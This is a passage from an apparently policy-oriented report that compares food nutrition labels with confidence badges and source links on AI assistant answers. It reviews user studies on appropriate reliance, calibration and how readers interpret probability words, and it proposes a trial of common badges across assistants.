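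The FDA also expects companies to spend more on changing recipes than on changing labels. It estimates that its rule would cost companies about $105 million a year for new labels and $227 million a year for reformulation, although reformulation is "not a requirement or goal". The total is about $333 million a year, or roughly a dollar for each American, and companies may pass some of it on in higher prices. The FDA didn't put a monetary value on the benefits.

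Governments can also pursue reformulation without a front label. *Monitoring the nutrition quality of Europe's food offer* (Publications Office of the EU, 2026) describes reformulation policies as among the most cost-effective ways to improve diets. It compares breakfast cereals, bread, dairy products, deli meats and soft drinks in 21 European countries, and finds wide differences in the sugar, fat, salt and fibre of similar products. If a cereal with less sugar sells well in one country, its makers can probably use less sugar elsewhere.

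For AI, the equivalent of a new recipe is a more accurate model. The assistant described earlier gets almost a third of its answers on drug interactions wrong. Halving that rate would make it much safer than adding a warning to each answer would, if most patients ignored the warnings. A common label might push the provider to improve the model, but only if there were no easier way to get a better label. An AI provider could inflate its confidence estimates instead, whereas a cereal company can lose its sugar warning only by changing the cereal.

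The comparison with food therefore favours publishing error rates over putting confidence badges on answers. A Nutri-Score is the same on every pack of a product, so it resembles a grade for a whole assistant, which outsiders can check. Several grades would also work better than one pass mark, because a poor product could then gain from each improvement. Under Chile's system, the chocolate spread gains nothing by losing 10 g of sugar, but on a five-level scale it might move from E to D.

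### Who benefits least

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued that disclosure helps educated people most. Evidence from food labels partly supports this, but the gap depends heavily on the label's design. In *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Proposed Front-of-Package Label*, Huang, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 5,000 American shoppers to compare pairs of products and say which was healthier. Each person saw one of six types of label. They then compared people with higher and lower nutrition literacy, roughly the ability to understand and use information about food.

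With the FDA's Nutrition Info box, people with higher literacy did 12 to 13 percentage points better than those with lower literacy. With a spectrum label, the gap was about 3 points. This is awkward for the FDA, which had promoted the box as a help to people "who have lower nutrition knowledge". To use the box, a shopper has to weigh three ratings against each other and decide, for example, whether high sodium is worse than high sugar, which isn't necessary with a spectrum label.

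Every label in the study still improved understanding compared with the current American labels. Principal investigator Jason Block suggested that the FDA pair the box with extensive education for people with lower literacy or consider another design. Education would be expensive and has had mixed results with hazard symbols.

The evidence on actual purchases is less clear. Grummon and colleagues found that the labels' effects didn't differ by nutrition literacy, income or education. The Nutrition Info label had no detectable effect on anyone's purchases. The finding is more encouraging for spectrum labels, which seem to have improved purchases among poorer and less educated shoppers too.

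Even so, researchers have studied poorer shoppers too little. In the Cochrane review of calorie labels, 18 of the 25 studies involved people of high socioeconomic status, and only one involved solely people of low status. Moreno-Mattar and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether compulsory labels narrow or widen inequality. The FDA reports that men, people with less education and people on lower incomes use the existing nutrition table less often, but that alone doesn't show how they would respond to a simpler label.

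Huang and colleagues' result is a good but not conclusive reason to prefer a label such as "probably right" or a simple scale to separate figures for confidence, sources and risk. A shopper who misjudges a cereal can choose again next week, so a single grade on food does limited harm. But a patient may need to know that an AI answer is well sourced yet dangerous if wrong, and a single grade would hide that.

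### What voluntary labels leave out

A company that can choose whether to show a grade has an obvious reason to show only the good ones. Suppose a shop sells four yogurts that would score A, B, D and E, and only the makers of the first two print their grades. A shopper can see that the A is better than the B, but can't distinguish the D from the E. She may not suspect that the unlabelled yogurts are worse. Players in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game made much the same mistake when they weren't suspicious enough of players who disclosed nothing.

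Australian companies seem to have used the Health Star Rating in this way. Jones, Shahid and Neal (2018), in *Uptake of Australia's Health Star Rating System*, found the stars on fewer than a third of eligible products three years after the launch. More than three-quarters of the products that displayed them had at least three stars. A shopper who saw only those ratings would get too favourable an impression of the full range of products.

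Voluntary schemes can still become common. In the UK, packs must carry nutrition figures, but front labels are optional. Parallel Parliament's *Food* (2026) records a health minister telling Parliament in May that traffic-light labels are "widely used". Even so, companies could be leaving them off their worst products.

Companies can also leave a scheme when it gives their products worse grades. Danone had been a prominent user of Nutri-Score, but it removed the label from its dairy drinks after a revised formula lowered the grades of many such drinks. BakeryandSnacks' *Nutri-score abandoned by European Commission* (2025) reports that Danone had criticised the label's complexities, and quotes a food lawyer saying that not all businesses were satisfied with the new algorithm. Danone may have had a fair complaint about how the formula treats yogurt drinks. But a regulator will find it hard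 to correct mistakes in a scale if companies remove the label from products whose grades fall.

An AI provider could do the same more easily, because it has no packaging to reprint. It could show a confidence badge while its assistant did well in tests and remove the badge after a stricter test. Google seems to have dropped Gemini's coloured highlights, whatever its reasons, and no rule required it to keep them or explain. A compulsory label would prevent such withdrawals. A voluntary scheme could partly prevent them by requiring members to label all their products and give a year's notice before leaving.

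### Does one label work better than several?

None of these trials or reviews isolates the benefit of having one label instead of several. Researchers have compared a label with no label, and one design with another, but each participant saw a single system on every product. The French supermarkets used one label per shop. Chile went from no compulsory front label to a single compulsory one, so a study of the change can't separate the benefit of the warning from the benefit of using the same one everywhere.

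Grummon and colleagues came closest to testing a mix of labelling systems, because two of their groups saw positive labels together with another system. Neither combination led to healthier purchases than positive labels alone. But those labels were designed to complement each other, and the same rules applied to the whole shop, so nobody had to compare products labelled under different systems, such as a yogurt with four stars and one graded B.

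There is a good theoretical argument for a common label in that situation, since even a shopper who knows both schemes well can't rank a four-star yogurt against one rated B unless she also knows how each formula works. She can partly get around this by comparing the sugar and fat in the tables on the back of the packs. AI assistants have no such table, so a common scale might help more for them than for food, but this is a guess that the food trials can't confirm.

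Companies may want a common label because selling the same product with a different label in each country is inconvenient. A commentator quoted by Food Manufacture predicted that the food industry might eventually ask the Commission to harmonise front labels if each country adopted its own. AI providers have a weaker incentive, since changing what a screen shows in France costs much less than printing separate boxes.

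A trial could settle fairly cheaply whether a common label helps shoppers choose healthier food. Researchers would build an online shop with several brands and offer everyone the same products. One group would see Nutri-Score on every brand. The other would see Nutri-Score on some brands, stars on others and traffic lights on the rest. If the first group chose healthier food across brands, the difference would be the gain from a common label. The same experiment would work for AI. One group would see answers from three assistants rated on a single confidence scale, and the other would see the same answers with a different scale for each assistant. Researchers would count how many correct answers each group accepted and how many wrong ones it rejected.

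## Do confidence and source indicators improve users' judgement of AI answers?

A confidence badge or a source link helps users if it leads them to accept more correct AI answers and reject more wrong ones. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, and accepting a wrong answer over-reliance. In the largest experiment so far, people noticed confidence labels and adjusted their ratings slightly. Smaller experiments that tracked decisions suggest source links help a little, but confidence scores on hard medical answers made no detectable difference to accuracy. No trial found so far compares indicators shared across providers with provider-specific ones.

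### Why more trust or less trust proves nothing

Suppose four groups of people see the same 100 answers, 80 correct and 20 wrong. One group sees no badge, and each of the other three sees a different badge.

| Badge | Correct answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | All answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 (80%) | 14 (70%) | 78 | 70 |
| Reassuring | 72 (90%) | 16 (80%) | 88 | 76 |
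| Alarming | 52 (65%) | 11 (55%) | 63 | 61 |
| Informative | 68 (85%) | 4 (20%) | 72 | 84 |

The reassuring badge makes people trust the assistant more and the alarming badge makes them trust it less, but neither helps them tell correct answers from wrong ones. People accept correct answers only 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones with either badge, the same as with no badge. With the informative badge, the gap is 65 points. But people who see the informative badge accept fewer answers overall than people who see no badge, so a researcher who only asked how much they trust the assistant might conclude that the badge had done harm.

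Counting good decisions can also mislead. People make 76 good decisions with the reassuring badge and 70 with no badge, because most of the answers are correct. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would make 80. But the reassuring badge also leads people to accept two more wrong answers, and if those concern blood thinners, the harm could matter more than the higher score. An experiment therefore needs to report how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The difference between the two rates is a reasonable summary.

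### The largest experiment

In October 2026 Warren and colleagues published three linked studies of how people judge AI answers. The first consisted of the eight interviews described earlier, in which people disagreed about what "85%" meant and several switched between meanings mid-interview. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a word. They were forgiving about a correct answer marked "low", but not about a wrong one marked "high", which one 17-year-old said would make him very angry and probably lead him to stop using AI.

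The second study surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes and 42% for games and role-play. About four in five had noticed a false or inaccurate answer in the previous month. Almost everyone reported checking answers sometimes, but only 14 people said they always did. They usually searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was, although few people may know that they can.

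For the experiment, 5,151 American adults each looked at a screenshot of one question and one answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct amount. The answer appeared in one of six ways:

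- with no indicator
- with a "high" or "low" confidence label beneath it
- with the same label in a more prominent chat bubble
- with a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- with icons showing its sources
- with source icons and a sentence that sounded confident or doubtful, such as "Plant experts agree"

People who saw a high-confidence sign rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence sign rated it at 3.62. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the high-confidence sign would give the higher rating roughly 55 times in 100.

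In the same analysis, correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the label influenced people as much as whether the answer was true. The label carried no information, because the researchers had put "high" and "low" on correct and wrong answers alike. They found no evidence that its effect differed between correct and wrong answers. A "high" label assigned this way is the reassuring badge from the table. An accurate label would have pushed people in the right direction, but this experiment suggests that the effect would be small.

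The type of indicator mattered even less, and no two of the six displays differed reliably in how accurate people thought the answer was. Initial trust was slightly lower with the percentage, which most interviewees had preferred, than with the plain label or the source icons. Lower trust isn't necessarily a fault, since half of the answers in the study were wrong by design.

The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was correct and asked again about trust. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect. Among people who had seen a confidence sign, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Wrong answers marked "high" reduced trust the most. This gives providers a reason not to mark answers "high" too freely, but only for questions where users find out about the mistake.

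People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others whichever confidence indicator they saw. Warren and her colleagues suggest that confidence indicators may be less effective for medicine, but in their test, the effect of a "high" rather than "low" indicator on perceived accuracy didn't differ significantly between topics. The medical answers also ended by telling the reader to consult a professional, which the gardening and maths answers didn't, and this may explain some of the difference in ratings.

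The experiment is large but very different from ordinary use. Each participant saw one screenshot, couldn't click on anything and had no decision to make, so nobody could learn over time how much to trust a label. All participants were Americans who already used AI. Four of the six authors list Meta as an affiliation. Meta offers its own assistant and so has an interest in how governments regulate these labels, though the results don't obviously favour the company.

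### Knowing that an answer is doubtful

Labels that match a model's real confidence can help people judge which answers are right, at least in a laboratory. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 301 people saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, but didn't show it to the participants.

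The models were much better than people at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones. On AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, and they tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the university's announcement (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers calls this "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

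Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answer but didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A provider could make an assistant seem more reliable by lengthening its explanations, and rules about badges wouldn't prevent that.

The researchers next had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. They then picked out the cases in which the wording happened to match that confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were more accurate and people were better at spotting wrong answers. This is encouraging, but the researchers selected the matching cases afterwards, so nobody used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

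The better estimates also didn't lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and their accuracy was almost the same as the model's. When they overruled it, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. With matched wording, they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the correct one, and their accuracy didn't improve.

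An experiment that forces people to supply the right answer themselves seems a harsh test of an indicator. A patient who doubts an answer about two medicines can ring a pharmacist instead of working out the pharmacology herself. The experiment will miss this benefit, so a fair test should let people reject an answer or check it.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment on hedged wording with 404 people. When the system used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Based on an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to less over-reliance on wrong answers, although some over-reliance remained. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

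*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports even larger differences between phrases. Nobody relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 92% relied on one that began "I'm completely sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. These older results show that hedges affect whether people rely on an answer. But hedges help only if they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong, and Tao and colleagues found that most models place them poorly unless the prompt is carefully designed.

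An AI's display of certainty can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence was about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and about 5.6 when it was low. The type of explanation made no difference. If the AI's certainty is misplaced, users may make the wrong decision and be harder to persuade that it is wrong.

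### Source links and the answers people accept

The best evidence that an indicator can improve decisions is for sources. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional AI assistant. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves.

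| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right and the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. Adding sources to a bare answer raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as an indicator should. Adding explanations raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers, as the reassuring badge did.

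Real assistants nearly always explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between explained answers with and without sources. In that comparison, adding sources reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 82.8% to 76.9%, a useful improvement that still left most wrong answers accepted.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one in every answer that included sources. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked on a source and 24% of the time if they didn't. The links may not explain all of this difference, because the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Participants who saw sources were more confident in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong.

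These sources were better than users can expect in practice. The researchers found that all of them were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate even when Theta's answer wasn't, so anyone who opened one had a good chance of discovering the mistake. Real assistants did much worse in the broadcasters' tests, and a link that doesn't support the claim could still reassure the many people who never open it.

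Some people noticed mistakes without any indicator. The AI system Theta wrongly said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half (213 million of 430 million). People accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself in this way, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Polishing the explanation without correcting the answer could remove this clue.

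Showing users more detailed evidence doesn't necessarily change their behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that breaks an answer about academic papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. The same people used both this tool and a plainer one. They trusted the model less with the detailed display but didn't rely on it significantly less, so measuring trust alone would have suggested that the display made them more cautious. One explanation the researchers offer is that people became more sceptical of the model but more trusting of the tool that exposed its errors.

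### Confidence scores and highlighted words

Confidence scores did worse in a similar test. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. All had degrees, and none worked in medicine. They could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no scores, another saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw words shaded in darker red where the model was less certain.

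| Uncertainty display | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

None of the displays improved people's accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The single score, the closest of the three to a simple badge, had the smallest gap between correct and wrong answers, though the difference could be due to chance. The shaded words made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Perhaps when only a few words were red, people assumed the rest had been checked.

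Scores for each step had a different drawback. People who saw them clicked on links about 40% less often and searched the web about 30% less often than people who saw no scores. One explained that the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information already. If a badge replaces checking in this way, it has to be more reliable than the checking. People who saw the scores were also less sure of their own answers.

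Confidence scores could still be useful despite this result. The researchers deliberately used the model's scores without selecting the good ones, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong, so an informative score might have done better. They also sized the study to detect large effects, such as a rise in a yes-or-no outcome from 50% to 67%, so it could easily have missed a gain of five points. And because each display used a different way of calculating uncertainty, the experiment can't show whether the shading or the numbers behind it made people more likely to agree.

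Highlighting can also make people too cautious. Warren and her colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. This effect is closer to that of the alarming badge than that of the informative one.

Confidence scores may help people more when they come with advice on what to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of presenting doubts about a long AI answer. The plain version marked each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The U-Lens version used the same confidence calculations, but also listed the most doubtful points in order, explained what might be wrong with each and suggested how to check it. Eighteen people used both versions on different answers and could make up to five checks per answer.

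People wasted an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements that contained no error when they used the plain labels, compared with 0.13 when they used U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes rather than 29. They judged 72.5% of the statements they checked correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the plain labels, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. All the participants were between 18 and 26. Some worried that they would overlook errors the system hadn't marked, and one said there was "no way" he would verify an unmarked sentence.

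The result counts against standardising a three-level badge, which was the weaker design here. A law could avoid the problem by defining "low" and letting providers add explanations and suggested checks. But the advantage of U-Lens was that it directed people's effort, and nobody has shown that this advantage would persist when people ask a quick question on a phone.

### A trial of common indicators

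Each participant in these experiments used one assistant, or one display at a time, so the experiments did not test whether people who learn a badge with one provider can understand it with another. Supporters of a common standard promise this transfer as its main benefit. The short online trial described earlier for food labels could be adapted to test it, but participants would need several weeks to learn what the badges mean.

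Researchers could collect real answers about health, law and everyday matters from three assistants, and have experts mark each one right or wrong. They would test each assistant on thousands of similar questions beforehand, so that the percentages behind the badges were well calibrated. The assistants would have invented names, to keep brand reputations out of the results. Everyone would see answers from the same pool, and chance would decide which of four groups each person joined:

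- No badge. People see only the answers and their links.
- Separate badges. One assistant shows a green tick from 70% confidence, another shows a gold star from 85%, and the third shows the words "high confidence" from 95%.
- Shared words. All three assistants show "high confidence", but each keeps its own threshold.
- Shared scale. All three assistants show "high confidence" from 90%.

Each person would judge 12 answers a week, four from each assistant, for four weeks. Of the 48 answers, 32 would be correct and 16 wrong. That is a higher error rate than users normally meet, though lower than in most of these experiments, because a trial with very few wrong answers would need to be much larger. People would say whether they would act on each answer, but wouldn't have to supply a better one. They could also check three answers a week against a page chosen by an expert, which would show whether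 the badges led them to check the right ones. At the end of each week they would find out whether each of a random quarter of the answers was correct, since in real life people discover only some mistakes.

In the fifth week, a fourth, unfamiliar assistant would answer 12 more questions. The shared-scale group would see the badge they already knew, with the same meaning. The shared-words group would see the same words with a new threshold, and the separate-badges group would see a new badge. If common indicators save people from learning each provider's system, the benefit should be clearest with this fourth assistant.

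The main measure would be the share of correct answers people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept, over the first four weeks. The researchers would also report each share separately, the results for the fifth week, how many checks people used on wrong answers, and how long people took. They should compare people with more and less education to see whether badges mostly help the more educated. They could also ask about trust, but only to see how badly it predicts decisions. Losing money for mistakes would encourage people to take care. Participants in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) lost $0.25 of their bonus for each incorrect judgement, and the same penalty would work here.

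The trial would have to be much bigger than most of its predecessors, because a realistic benefit is small. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting and *s* is the standard deviation of the gap across people. The other two numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose people without badges accept 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, close to what Villavicencio and colleagues found. Their planning figure for how much people vary in general readiness to agree then implies an *s* of about 31 points. Each group needs about 600 people to detect a five-point improvement in the gap.

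Some people would drop out or fail attention checks. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 30% of their recruits from a single session, and a five-week study could easily lose more. At a 30% loss, the researchers would need to recruit about 860 people per group, or roughly 3,400 in all. With 600 left in each group, they could detect a difference of about six points using the fifth week's data alone. If each answer took three minutes and the researchers paid $12 an hour, as in the medical experiment, participants would cost about $120,000 before bonuses, which is little compared with the cost of designing and enforcing a badge for every major assistant.

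The most useful comparison is between the shared scale and the separate badges. If the shared scale widened the gap by five points or more, regulators would have their first direct evidence for standardisation. If the two did equally well and both did better than no badge, governments could require providers to show confidence without standardising how they show it. If neither did better than no badge, the money would be better spent on making the answers more accurate. The shared-words group would test whether it is harmful to agree on a label before agreeing on how to measure it. If that group did worse than the group with separate badges, a voluntary agreement on wording alone would be worse than no agreement.

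## How readers misread common labels

Users could misread shared labels even if every provider applied them correctly, as people already do with older labels. They attach different probabilities to the same word, assume that anything without a warning is sound, stop noticing warnings they see every day, and read too much into reassuring symbols. Each problem has a partial remedy, but some remedies conflict, so regulators would have to choose between marking every answer and marking only the doubtful ones.

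### What "likely" means to readers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses a common scale of seven phrases, each with a fixed meaning, to describe probability. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%. IPCC reports include a table of these definitions.

In a study described in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), Budescu and his colleagues showed eight IPCC sentences to almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the probability phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu is a professor, the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%. That reading leaves a 30% chance that the statement is wrong, at least three times what the IPCC meant.

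In a study of how people interpret the IPCC's probability phrases, one group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the range beside each phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's readings were closer to the IPCC's definitions and differed less between languages. For the most extreme phrases, twice as many of its readings matched the definitions as in the first group. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even when people were shown the figures, only 40% gave matching percentages. Budescu told them that some people's own views of the events may have influenced their estimates. A patient's distrust of a medicine might similarly affect how they interpret an AI's "95%".

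Budescu also criticises the IPCC's definitions because its ranges for extreme phrases are much narrower than the ranges people give them in everyday use. He and his colleagues based new ranges on Americans' everyday readings. About 40% of British and Australian readings fell within these, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. An AI regulator could likewise choose words to fit its thresholds, which would make the label clearer but wouldn't make any answer more reliable.

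NATO gives its intelligence analysts a similar scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. In an online experiment, about 1,200 North American adults saw the scale and then an invented forecast about civilians in danger. When the forecast gave only the word, the median estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". People distinguished the two much better when the forecast gave the range, and equally well with or without the word beside it. Seeing the scale again before answering helped people who had only the word, but they still did worse than those given the range in the forecast. So a definition of "high confidence" on a provider's help page would probably be a poor substitute for a number on the badge.

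Verbal labels can lead patients to overestimate the risk of a medicine's side effects, even when the number is given too. In EU leaflets, "common" means that a side effect may affect up to 1 in 10 people and "rare" means up to 1 in 1,000. Knapp, Raynor and Berry tested such terms in 2004 with a side effect that about 2.5% of patients get. Patients who read that it was "common" put the chance at 34% on average, while those who read the figure put it at 8%. In 2016, Knapp, Gardner and Woolf compared phrases such as "up to 1 in 10" with the same phrases plus the official word. People overestimated the risk in both cases, but far more when the word was included.

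*Numerically Bounded Linguistic Probability Schemes Are Unlikely to Communicate Uncertainty Effectively* (Mandel, Wallsten and Budescu, 2021) criticises the whole practice of tying phrases to fixed ranges. This goes further than Budescu's 2016 advice to keep the IPCC's seven phrases and always print a range beside them. The medicine results support the 2021 paper's position, and the NATO results suggest that the words add little. People also tend to prefer words when they state a probability but numbers when they receive one, and users of AI assistants are receiving them.

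*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, and in which they read the same phrase as a higher chance when the consequences were more severe. Readers might therefore think an error is more likely when the label "An error is possible" appears on an answer about chemotherapy than on one about a recipe, even if the error rates were equal.

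### What "likely" means to a model

Language models rank words such as "unlikely" and "possible" in broadly the same order as people do, but assign them different probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the probabilities that 19 models assigned to 11 such expressions with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models gave higher numbers for most expressions, with the largest gap for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. If a model assigns "unlikely" a higher probability than people do and tells a patient that side effects are unlikely, the patient will tend to infer a lower chance than the model's figure. The human averages are decades old, however, so some of the gap may reflect changes in how people use the words.

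Some models also use probability phrases inconsistently. Petridis and his colleagues asked each model to turn a percentage into a phrase and, separately, to turn that phrase back into a percentage. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original figures by about 4 percentage points on average. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was off by 28 points, slightly worse than if it had answered "50%" every time.

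Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found similar differences in older models in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. GPT-4's estimates differed from people's for 12 of 17 expressions, and the median gap for "likely" was 15 points. Wilkinson (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, quotes Kejriwal's summary that a model might use "likely" for an 80% chance while readers typically take it as closer to 65%. Wilkinson suggests that companies use a green "High Likelihood" badge instead of a hedged paragraph, but without a number the badge would be just as vague.

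A model's definition of a phrase may also differ from how often it is right when it uses that phrase. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated values for GPT-4o's phrases based on whether its answers to science questions were correct. The value for "very likely" was 0.36, compared with 0.85 for people. These values shouldn't be taken literally, because "likely" got exactly 0 and "absolutely certain" exactly 1, which suggests scarce data or a stretched scale. But values fitted to one model also worked for others, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. A common list of phrases could therefore help users to rank answers roughly, but one table of percentages wouldn't suit every model.

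Retraining could bring models closer to a common scale for phrases such as "very likely", but regulators would still have to choose the scale. On Eikema and colleagues' scale, "very likely" means 80–90%, while the IPCC uses it for probabilities above 90%. An assistant trained on Eikema and colleagues' scale could use the phrase in both senses in one paragraph when summarising a climate report.

Providers could avoid much of this misreading by writing on the badge what it counts, for example "About 9 in 10 answers with this label are correct". This would also help with the confusion that Warren and colleagues' interviewees had about what a percentage measured. A regulator would still have to test the wording, and the sentence would be true only if the provider had measured the accuracy of those answers.

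### When no warning looks like approval

A warning on some items can make the others look more trustworthy. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 news headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. The second group saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. The second group rated the marked headlines as somewhat less accurate than the first group did, but rated the unmarked ones, including the false ones, as more accurate.

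Trusting a headline more because fact-checkers haven't marked it as false can be reasonable. Suppose half of all headlines are false and fact-checkers mark 40% of the false ones. Out of 100 headlines, 50 true and 30 false ones have no mark, so an unmarked headline has a 62.5% chance of being true, up from 50%. A reader who knows this should trust it slightly more. But if she overestimates the checkers' coverage and thinks they catch 90% of false headlines, she will put the chance at 91%.

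In a second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing. Marking some false headlines "FALSE" again made people more willing to consider sharing the unmarked ones. When some true headlines were also marked "TRUE", the effect slightly reversed. A substantial share of people who saw only "FALSE" marks thought the unmarked headlines had been verified, and far fewer thought so when both marks were used.

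Explaining a labelling policy may not stop readers from misreading the labels. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the implied truth effect persists even when researchers explain the policy to participants. It also describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, in which attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Researchers therefore need to test labels on a series of items. Warren and her colleagues showed each person a single answer, so their experiment couldn't measure how a badge on one answer affects trust in the next.

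Labels on AI images have a similar side effect. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge 24 social media posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Some people saw no labels, while others saw "AI-Generated" on the AI images, though for one group a third of the posts were mislabelled.

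The labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims illustrated with AI images. People correctly judged these claims false 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI ones. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have treated a label about the image's origin as evidence about the claim, even though a genuine photograph of a flood can accompany a lie about where the flood happened.

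A label that addresses the danger directly may work better. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels describing how content was made with warnings that it could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that only identified AI content had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, and the warnings were better suited to discouraging sharing.

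Marking only an AI assistant's doubtful answers helps if users find more errors by checking the marked answers than they found by checking without marks. Suppose a user gets 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Without marks, she checks 300 at random and finds about 30 errors. With marks, she checks only the marked answers. If those include 60 errors, she finds about twice as many as before. If they include only 20, she finds fewer and may also be more confident in the unmarked answers.

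### Warnings that people stop noticing

California's experience shows the drawback of warning about everything, which is the simplest way to avoid false reassurance. Proposition 65, which the state's voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 listed chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. Businesses must generally warn about a cancer risk unless lifetime exposure would cause no more than one extra case per 100,000 people exposed. Warnings have appeared in car parks, hotels, restaurants and coffee shops.

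California's Proposition 65 gives businesses a strong reason to warn too much. An unnecessary sign costs almost nothing, but a missing one can cost up to $2,500 a day per violation. Private citizens can sue and keep a quarter of the penalty, and the business has to prove that an exposure is low enough to be exempt. In 2018, a judge ruled against coffee companies that had sold coffee without a warning about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans are roasted. The state exempted coffee the following year, after concluding that drinking it posed no significant cancer risk.

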